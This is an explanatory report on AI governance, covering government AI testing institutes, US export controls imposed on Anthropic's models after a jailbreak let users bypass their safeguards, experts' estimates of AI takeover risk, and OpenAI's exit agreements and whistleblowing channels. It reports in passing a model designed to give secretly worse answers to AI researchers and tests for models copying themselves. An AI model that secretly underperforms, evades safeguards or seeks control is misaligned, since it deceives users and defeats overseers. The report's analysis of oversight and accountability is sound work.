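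Ball has deeper doubts about whether the American state can adapt at all. He told WBUR that the large regulatory agencies that grew up after the New Deal rest on assumptions that AI may overturn. His main example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines largely on the basis of clinical trials, in which many people with the same disease take the same drug and researchers compare the results. If AI can design a different treatment for each patient, there may be no group taking the same drug to test. Ball did not think the United States had enough "flex in the joints" to make changes of this size easily. He blamed culture and broken politics as well as technology, and feared that the country might end up with something like an imperial presidency.

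Independent audits suit both Buchanan and Ball because they add government oversight, which Buchanan wants, and leave the technical work to private organisations, which Ball has long preferred. Ball's *Biography*, written before he joined OpenAI, lists two organisations that might do this work, METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, among the groups he advised.

### Expertise and pay

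Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025. The Biden administration had created the institute to test frontier models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and later renamed it again to include the words "Super Intelligence". In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk he gave two months after leaving, Reich (2025) said that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, so the Commerce Department set it up with "couch change" from its existing budget. Congress passed no law establishing the institute, but it did allow up to $10 million for it in a 2024 spending package, so Reich's claim that it was never funded is a little strong.

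In the summer of 2024 the institute's whole team was 20 or 25 people. Reich joked that his main qualification was that he cost the government nothing, since Stanford paid his salary under a law that lets universities and foundations fund people to work as federal employees. This brings in experts cheaply, but it is a poor basis for a permanent testing body because the lender may want them back. Reich left partly because his sabbatical was running out. By May 2026, according to Ball and Buchanan, the institute had also gone a long time without a director and badly needed more experts and money.

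Britain spends much more than the United States on its AI institute. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget at about £66 million and its American counterpart's at $10 million. The columnist's figures leave out borrowed staff like Reich, but the gap is too large for them to explain much of it.

Neither government can easily match what AI companies pay. Reich recalled a colleague thanking the institute's staff for giving up higher salaries in industry. Reich objected that they were working for a democratic government on the century's most consequential technology, and that nobody should need thanking for choosing this over a startup. A sense of duty attracts some excellent people. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training method that made ChatGPT possible, started at the institute on the same day as Reich and stayed until 2026. But a government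 that needs hundreds of such people can't count on all of them feeling that duty.

Serving officials also see the shortage of expertise. NDTV's *AI Advancing Too Fast?* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK research funder, warned that the public sector understands likely breakthroughs much less well than AI companies do.

### Access to models and legal authority

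The American institute tested models before release because the companies let it. The Biden White House negotiated voluntary commitments with them in 2023. Reich, who wasn't part of the negotiations, thought they had probably been easy. With government testing, each company could say that it was not "grading our own homework", and the tests might help protect it from liability after an accident.

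As of March 2025, Reich knew of no company that had withdrawn. But a company has much less reason to agree to testing if it expects an embarrassing result, and the institute could not require it. The institute also did not make rules; its job was to inform the officials and legislators who could. Reich also worried that the public would mistake its tests for a certification of safety. The tests covered a few dangers, mainly involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models copying themselves, and did not cover most ordinary uses.

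The British institute has more money, but it is also a research organisation, not a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. If it became a regulator, it could demand access instead of asking for it, though companies might then offer less voluntarily.

Reich thought legal powers wouldn't achieve much without technical standards. A legislature can require digital watermarks on AI-generated pictures, for example, but someone still has to decide what counts as a watermark and how to check for it. He considered AI an immature profession in which each company made up its own safety tests and called them "red teaming". He therefore wanted researchers to change professional bodies, such as the organisations that run the main AI conferences, while governments changed the law.

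### The export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model's release without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a commercial version of Mythos, its model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards, but someone found a jailbreak, a way to make the model ignore them. Page writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the White House about it. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

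Ball attacked the decision in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that he was inclined to sympathise with the administration, but complained that there was no actual policy to criticise. Nobody outside knew which officials had demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable, how serious the jailbreak was, or how clearly they had explained the problem to the company.

The government had also been sending contradictory signals. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI "czar", had played down what Mythos could do. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing before release and stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its controls. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use the company's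 models. Ball wrote that, on paper, Anthropic had every reason to think it could release Fable.

But Ball also thought Anthropic had been naive, because everyone knew that the administration regarded it as a political enemy. In practice, he wrote, a developer now needed the government's explicit approval before releasing a frontier model. This advice isn't much use to a company trying to obey the rules. If the published policy doesn't count, the company has to guess what officials want. Ball did not explain what Anthropic should have done instead.

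As a remedy, Ball wanted Congress to pass a law that would restrain the government as well as the industry. He did not want an FDA for AI, but he wanted procedures like those the FDA follows when it rejects a drug. The agency has to give detailed written reasons, and the manufacturer can appeal, eventually to a court.

Ball thought politicians could settle some questions about AI. For example, Anthropic initially designed Fable to give secretly worse answers to people doing frontier AI research, and backed down after complaints. Anyone can see that this is unfair without running a test. But judging how dangerous a jailbreak is takes technical knowledge, and Ball argued that the officials who decided had little of it, were short of time and disliked the company. America's small testing institute had experts but no power to block a release.

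Ball borrowed his longer-term answer from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Elected governments would decide how much risk to accept, and competing private bodies would work out how to test for it. Competition should help the tests keep up with the technology, but it might also reward the most lenient tester. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. A government would need its own experts to notice lenient testing, so private testing only partly solves the staffing problem.

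The administration may have had a better case than Ball could see. If the jailbreak let people use one of the world's best hacking models, a quick, clumsy response might have been better than a careful one that took months, and the government would have had good reason to keep the details secret. But it could still have told Anthropic what to fix, and Ball could not tell whether it had done so.

Ball had complained about arbitrary power before the export controls. In March 2026 the Hoover Institution (2026) published an interview with him about the Pentagon dispute, and in another interview, with Persuasion, he discussed mass surveillance. A government that needs people to read private records can watch only some of the population, but AI could read all of the records. Ball therefore worries about what a capable government might do, as well as about governments that lack capability.

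### How fast governments should move

Reich was fairly relaxed about governments falling behind. He called it "a feature, not a bug of democracy", arguing that rules written before a technology matures often turn out badly. He said policy changes either gradually or in a rush after a catastrophe, as when Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. He advised people worried about AI to draft ambitious laws in advance, and thought too few were doing so. When an audience member called the government radically unprepared, he agreed and said society was too.

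Geoffrey Irving, who has left the UK AI Security Institute and is now chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, has called for a pause in AI development now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he wrote that there was about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, and that what people did in the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. The figure, which he does not claim is precise, reflects his view that experts still disagree about the most basic questions. He expects them to go on disagreeing until it is too late to change course.

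The odds aren't necessarily even just because the argument is unresolved, and readers who find one side much more convincing will estimate them differently. But Irving's main point, which doesn't depend on the odds, is that a government that waits for experts to agree has in effect decided to let development continue.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) tie the risk more directly to weak institutions. Christiano was head of safety at the American institute and still advises it. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast as they can. He hopes the odds will be better than that because he expects some precautions. He thinks the world should probably slow AI development now, until it has the security, governance and risk management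 to slow it more sharply later.

The two former government scientists give similar odds, but their estimates are not independent. Both worked at OpenAI, and in 2018 they co-wrote a paper on how to make advanced AI safe. Ball, who was in government at about the same time, has been much more sceptical about a sudden takeover, because AI would depend on machines and infrastructure that take decades to build.

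Much of the disagreement with Reich is about whether a society could recover from the first AI catastrophe. After something like a bad cyberattack, a government can learn from what happened and pass the law that Reich's readers have drafted, but nobody will be able to use that draft if people permanently lose control of AI.

### What former officials cannot say

Former officials have said much less than former company employees, and they have mostly discussed budgets, laws and procedures that outsiders could already see. Buchanan, Ball and Reich do not base any of their criticism on unpublished test results. There are also few former officials, since the whole American institute was once about the size of a school class.

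Officials can go to prison for revealing secrets they handled, and the institute specialised in subjects where details are often classified, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also handled some companies' secrets, and Reich mentioned detailed agreements with developers on when it could share information about its tests. A former tester may therefore have to keep secrets for both a government and a company.

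Many Americans who had access to the most sensitive intelligence must also, for the rest of their lives, submit relevant writing for review before publishing it. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over his earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information. Reviews can take months, a serious obstacle to writing about an AI model that may be out of date by then. British officials face similar restrictions under the Official Secrets Act and civil service rules.

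Party loyalty also makes appointees careful, since they usually owe their jobs to one party and may hope to return when it next wins an election. Buchanan has a further reason for caution in discussing the Biden years, because he helped write the policies. Reich calls him one of the chief architects of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Some officials take roles at or connected to AI companies after leaving government. When the joint essay appeared, Buchanan was advising AI and cybersecurity companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, went to Anthropic. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks only for himself. British civil servants may need permission for such moves, and American law restricts how former senior officials can lobby their old departments, but neither country completely bans former officials from working for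 AI companies.

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, profiles Ball in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), its series on officials with ties to industry. Ball published his attack on the export controls in the same week that he announced his move to OpenAI. The controls had just taken two products away from one of OpenAI's main rivals, so his argument went against his new employer's most immediate interest, although every developer would gain from more predictable rules.

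### How serving officials have answered

A month later, Ball's position was more convenient for OpenAI. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a cheap and powerful model that anyone could download. Ball posted that several federal departments had blocked their staff from using Chinese AI, "citing ill-justified claims of danger", and that this had already sent a message to regulated companies. Some readers thought he was recommending that the government scare American businesses away from Chinese models, but he said he was only predicting it.

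Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot", according to The Western Journal's *Pentagon Official Calls Ex-White House AI Architect 'Village Idiot'*. Michael's one substantive point was that the restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek came from an act of Congress. Sacks, by then a former official himself, accused the leading American companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. He has a point about OpenAI, which loses customers whenever businesses switch to a free model. But neither man's reply addressed Ball's argument in June that the government was making technical decisions without the knowledge or procedures to make them well.

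The British government responded more politely to the wave of extinction warnings in September 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, urged countries to "harden and build defenses". Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, reports that Narayan wanted Britain to take a lead in dealing with the threats. He spoke five days before Irving's essay appeared, so he wasn't responding to Irving. Dalrymple holds a similar view. He doubts that scientists will learn to make advanced AI fully reliable in time, and thinks that limiting the damage is the next best thing.

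Better defences would help against criminals using AI to break into hospitals or banks, and a government can start building them without waiting for other countries to agree. These defences would help much less in the case Irving fears most, where AI systems are better than the defenders at almost everything.

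## How have contracts and equity kept former employees quiet?

Until May 2024, OpenAI used former employees' vested equity, sometimes worth millions of dollars, to stop them criticising the company. It also required them to keep the arrangement secret, so outsiders could not tell that they were silent because of a contract. Governments can imprison former officials for revealing classified information, but OpenAI had no such power over its former employees, so it relied on their equity.

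### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units of a holding company called Aestas, which gave them a share of any future profits. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of an employee's grant normally vested, meaning the employee had earned it, after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Vox, the news site that exposed the exit agreements, explained that technology workers tend to think of vested equity as pay the company can no longer take back.

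But the Aestas agreement also gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel all their units, including the vested ones. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over things that have already happened, and employers often pay severance to get one. The agreement let OpenAI decide what wording it would accept, and OpenAI asked for much more than a promise not to sue.

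OpenAI (2024) repeated the 60-day deadline in its letter to people who had resigned, but its offer of the release expired after seven days. Vox obtained emails in which one employee asked for another week to review the documents and OpenAI insisted on the original deadline. When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

The release contained a non-disparagement clause that barred former employees from making "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause had no end date and no exception for true criticism, and it protected OpenAI's officers and investors as well as the company. Another clause required former employees to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and made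 them liable if any of those people disclosed the terms.

If a former employee broke these promises, OpenAI could demand the equity back and payment of its legal costs. Disputes would mostly go to private arbitration, so the public might never hear of them. Someone who signed to keep their equity could still lose it years later for criticising the company.

In return, departing employees got only the equity units they had already earned. A court might have refused to enforce the agreement, because a contract normally requires each side to give the other something new. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But employees who challenged the agreement in court would have risked losing their equity.

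One former employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that he could not take part in future tender offers if he did not sign. OpenAI's units do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees who want to sell usually have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets investors buy units. Someone shut out of every tender offer still owns the equity but may have no way to turn it into money. The Aestas agreement let OpenAI choose who could take part, so it could make a critic's equity almost useless and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

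### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, while TIME reported about $2 million. The figures may differ because equity in a private company has no daily market price. He estimated that the equity was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

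He was prepared to lose all of it when he refused to sign, and he had no assurance that he would keep it. OpenAI later said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even if they refused to sign, so by its account he lost nothing.

Most departing employees had weaker reasons to take the risk. Suppose a researcher with $1.7 million in equity saw only a 10% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat. Refusing to sign would still cost $170,000 on average, and the researcher might have had no plans to criticise the company anyway. Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence of what they thought about OpenAI's safety work, and the shortage of public criticism before May 2024 is poor evidence that people were satisfied.

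### How the terms became public

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the terms of OpenAI's agreement with former employees on Vox on 17 May 2024, the week that the heads of its Superalignment team left. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it.

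Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in its documents. He said he hadn't known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to believe. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement on 10 April 2023, and Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release or lose their units. Altman may have signed a long agreement without studying every clause. Kwon is less likely to have missed a condition in a short letter, although executives do sign standard forms without rereading them. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted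 the documents.

OpenAI then said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had signed, except for mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee. Senior employees are more likely to have negotiated a mutual clause, so the exception may cover some of the people who knew most.

Former employees soon confirmed that OpenAI was releasing people from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, listed former staff who had not said publicly whether they were free to criticise the company. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Painter, head of policy at the AI evaluator METR, came off the list after reporting that they had never signed such an agreement. Beth Barnes, who led METR, came off after reporting that OpenAI had recently released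 her. Her agreement did not necessarily affect anything METR published, but readers of an evaluator's reports should know if its head has promised not to criticise the developer being evaluated.

OpenAI still controlled tender offers after its concessions. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not address whether what they said could affect this. The following month, OpenAI reportedly told staff that current and former employees could take part in future tender offers on the same terms.

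### The complaint to the SEC

Companies that sell shares or similar investments in the United States must follow securities law, even if their shares do not trade publicly. The SEC enforces that law, and its Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule.

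An employer can break the rule even if nobody stays silent as a result. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without permission. The SEC knew of no employee who had stayed silent because of the warning.

OpenAI insiders used this rule in a complaint that became public in July 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. They asked the agency to investigate and to enforce its rules aggressively. According to Whistleblower Network News, they alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. They also said that OpenAI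 required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up government whistleblower rewards.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the whistleblowers' law firm, claimed in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) that OpenAI's contracts "block employees" from raising AI safety concerns with federal regulators.

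The 2024 exit release does not fully support that claim. It expressly allowed departing employees to give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations. But that permission was in the fifth paragraph, and the confidentiality clause several paragraphs later required the chief operating officer's written consent for any disclosure. Someone with a week to sign and no lawyer could easily have concluded that going to the SEC was forbidden. The whistleblowers may also have had other OpenAI contracts in mind, such as those employees signed when they joined.

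The allegation about rewards has more support. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. In the release, departing employees waived any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately owned energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made employees who left give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI could argue that its waiver covered only compensation from OpenAI, because another paragraph described it that way.

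OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The complaint led to a Senate inquiry within a month. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with the concern that OpenAI's agreements "may be stifling your employees" from making protected disclosures to regulators. The complaint's effect at the SEC is harder to trace, because the commission investigates in private and often closes cases without announcing it.

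Even if the SEC had upheld every allegation, its rule would have helped only people reporting possible violations of securities law, such as lying to investors about a model's safety tests.

### What confidentiality agreements still forbid

OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement clauses but did not release anyone from confidentiality. Kokotajlo had taken on no new obligations when he left, but the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still applied.

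A former researcher who writes that OpenAI is reckless may break a non-disparagement clause without revealing any secret. Publishing the results of an internal safety test may break a confidentiality agreement, even if the results make OpenAI look good. So a former employee who is free of the non-disparagement clause can criticize the company but may have to leave out the evidence.

OpenAI's 2024 release defined confidential information very broadly, covering the company's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies" as well as trade secrets and data. Read literally, this could have covered Jan Leike's complaint that his team struggled to get enough computing power. A court might not enforce all of this definition, but former employees have to decide what to publish before knowing what a court would do. In their June 2024 open letter, Kokotajlo and other insiders objected that broad confidentiality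 agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns.

AI developers also have good reasons for secrecy. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Test results may show which biological questions a model answers dangerously well, or how to get around its safeguards. Developers hold their customers' private data as well. Employees may also argue more honestly about risks if they don't expect their messages to be published.

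AI companies have reasons to make former employees keep technical details confidential, but none of them justifies forbidding those employees to say that the company is careless. One reason is theft. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit ventures in China. Another is that trade-secret law protects a company only if it has taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and confidentiality agreements are one of the usual steps.

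American law exempts some reports to the government from this secrecy. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. People can also include trade secrets in a lawsuit if they file them under seal, which keeps them from the public. If an employer leaves notice of this immunity out of an employee's confidentiality agreement, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the act.

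A researcher who thinks a developer has lied to the government about a dangerous model could therefore take the evidence to the agency concerned. The immunity would not cover giving it to a journalist or posting it online. It also might not protect someone who fears a disaster but doesn't suspect that anyone has broken the law. The act refers only to trade-secret law, so an employer might still be able to sue for breach of contract, although courts may refuse to enforce a contract that punishes people for reporting crimes.

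Employees who rely on the immunity may also have to defend themselves in court. In 2016 Timothy Loftus, an employee of the insurer Unum, took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. When Unum sued, he asked the judge to dismiss its trade-secret claim, citing the immunity. The judge refused because nobody had yet established which documents he had taken or whether he would use them only to report lawbreaking.

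### Exit terms at other companies

Piper wrote in 2024 that the other leading AI laboratories had no policy like OpenAI's, but some had used non-disparagement clauses in other ways. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had put such clauses in some severance agreements. He said Anthropic was removing them, that anyone who had signed one could reveal it, and that the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised that no such clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

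A non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement is less coercive than OpenAI's, because people who refuse to sign lose extra money rather than pay they have already earned. But it can still keep those who sign quiet for years. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), signed a severance agreement in 2017. When she published a critical memoir in March 2025, Meta used the agreement's clause to get an arbitrator's order that temporarily barred her from promoting the book. Meta called the book false and defamatory. The order did not stop her from testifying to the Senate a few weeks later, partly about Meta's AI and China.

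Google and Meta have less control over former employees' equity than OpenAI does, because their shares trade on the stock market and can be sold without the company's help once they vest. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some British staff to non-compete agreements of up to a year, paying them not to join a rival during that time. These agreements restrict where people work rather than what they say, though people may be less willing to criticise a company that is still paying them.

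The best clue to xAI's terms for departing employees comes from SpaceX, which bought it in 2026. SpaceX's stock rules reportedly let the company bar former employees from tender offers if it decided they had committed an "act of dishonesty" against it. Former OpenAI employees had worried about similar control. But the reports date from 2024, before the purchase, so they don't show what people leaving xAI now have to sign.

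### Equity and exit terms in 2026

OpenAI's promises of May 2024 seem to have made it easier for former employees to speak out. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson all criticised the company publicly soon after leaving, in 2025 and 2026. They might have done so anyway, as Kokotajlo did, but he had to risk most of his family's wealth.

Former employees have also been able to sell shares. Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, writes that more than 600 current and former employees reportedly took part in a tender offer that closed in October 2025. The average was at most $11 million each, though about 75 people reportedly sold the maximum of $30 million. The sale shows that OpenAI did not exclude former employees as a group, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI treated its critics like everyone else.

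The money at stake has also grown. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when Kokotajlo left and about $500 billion at the time of that tender offer. A $1.7 million stake that grew in line with the company would have been worth more than $10 million, ignoring any dilution from new shares. If OpenAI revived its old threat, far fewer people could afford to ignore it.

Some former employees still have much of their wealth tied up in the company they left. In July, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had started his own company the day before. He was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his locked-up vested equity, which he called a huge proportion of his net worth. Ho was worried about money rather than a ban on speaking, but anyone in his position has a reason to keep quiet about problems that could lower OpenAI's value, even without a non-disparagement clause.

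If OpenAI sells shares to the public, as it has been preparing to do, former employees should eventually be able to sell theirs without its permission. They would probably have to wait several months after the shares start trading, because companies usually stop insiders from selling during that period. A former employee who published a damaging criticism in those months would be unable to sell if the price fell.

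## Where can an insider take a concern, and how much should they disclose?

An insider who is free to speak still has to decide whom to tell, and most people start with their employer. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites a 2021 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The report found that three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. That figure leaves out people whose managers fixed the problem and people who gave up, so it cannot show how often internal reporting works.

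Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer learns that colleagues cut short a test for biological-weapons risks to meet a launch date. The people the researcher could tell have different powers, and telling some of them is much riskier than telling others.

### Inside the company

A manager can act fastest, perhaps by having the test finished that week. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary discussions, because people need a lot of context to evaluate them. This is sensible advice for most disagreements, but the manager may have approved the shorter test or have no say over the launch date. The researcher also risks getting a worse performance review or being quietly excluded from later projects. OpenAI prohibits retaliation, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management",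 so the researcher and the manager could easily disagree about the reason for a bad review.

An internal hotline lets the researcher go around the manager without giving a name. OpenAI's Compliance team runs one, the Integrity Line, and can use it to ask questions of people who report anonymously. When someone reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, and investigators gather documents and interview people. When someone raises a safety concern, Compliance instead checks with specialists whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. If senior staff knew that the test was incomplete and launched anyway, Compliance might find nothing to correct, unless those staff had intentionally broken a safety policy.

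Anonymity also offers little protection if only five people knew about the test. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially when company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers represent the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes this advice and cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure shows that keeping a concern inside the company doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going outside. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

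The board can overrule executives, and at OpenAI its Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch. However, the policy gives employees no direct route to the committee, since Compliance decides whether to pass a concern up. Directors also depend on executives for most of their information and may find it hard to act against them. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, who as OpenAI's chief scientist and a director had much more influence than an ordinary researcher would, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of repeatedly lying. After the board's attempt to remove Altman failed, Sutskever lost his board seat.

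### Outside the company

A third-party evaluator such as METR can judge technical evidence better than most officials, and may already have access to the model. But it can't order a developer to do anything, and it may lose its access if it publishes something the developer wants kept secret. A researcher who takes a concern to an evaluator also risks being accused of leaking. OpenAI tells staff that they are always free to report to outside authorities, but all the examples it gives are government bodies, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Contact with METR was part of the dispute when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026.

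Regulators can demand documents and, where a law applies, impose penalties. OpenAI's policy directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. But cutting short a voluntary test may break no law, and the regulator may have nobody who understands the evidence. AIWI's *Publications* describes a survey of employees at frontier developers in which none were confident that government would understand or act on their concerns. The unanimous result suggests a small sample, and people who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions may be unusually distrustful. Regulators also tend to investigate in private, so the researcher could risk their career and then hear nothing for months. Whether the employer may lawfully punish the researcher depends on which regulator receives the report and what it is about.

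Legislators can question executives in public and can together change the law. But a single legislator can't stop a launch, and may be more interested in attacking the company than in the details of a test. Testimony is usually public, so a witness gives up anonymity, and a private briefing can leak.

A journalist can look for other witnesses, put the allegation to the company and withhold the source's name. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo made an allegation about a test of GPT-4 in Bing, which had taken place in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model. Microsoft at first denied the allegation. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, later wrote to Altman that Microsoft had reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny. But a journalist cannot stop a company from searching its records for the source, and OpenAI lists media leaks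 as misconduct.

An insider can go public without anyone's permission, and a post can reach regulators and rival companies within hours. But nobody checks the post first, and the insider can't take it back once competitors or criminals have read it. Signing it also makes it easy for the company to fire or sue the insider.

AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even internally. It puts insiders in touch with lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants for legal defence. Through its Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information. Another nonprofit, Psst.org, lets technology workers deposit information in an encrypted "safe", and its lawyers look for matching accounts from others. This suits employees of large AI companies, who may each have seen only part of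 a problem and would be safer speaking together.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* proposed an order in which to approach these recipients. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had all left OpenAI, gave their names. So did Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

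The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let people raise concerns with any of these bodies or the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
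4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories wanted employees to be free to criticise in public at any time. They accepted that employees with confidential information should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until then.

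They did not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If a board hears a concern and rejects it, the employee may think the process failed while the board thinks it worked. In its current policy, OpenAI asks employees in this position to consider whether the decision was based on good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair for most decisions, but if the danger is extreme, an employee may care more about whether the decision was right than how it was made.

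OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but it did not commit to the four principles. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the company pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, and that DeepMind did not immediately comment. The company hotline did not give employees the anonymous route to regulators and independent experts that they had asked for, and Altman sat on the committee until that September.

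### What the companies' policies contain

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the original three-page policy with a 13-page version that covers safety concerns separately.

AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy, which the company said it was already rewriting. AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. Employees still had no stated right to appeal, and only those in the European Union had a written promise that OpenAI would generally ask for consent before revealing who they were. AIWI also warned that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate might give American employees no enforceable protection beyond existing law, because companies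 usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

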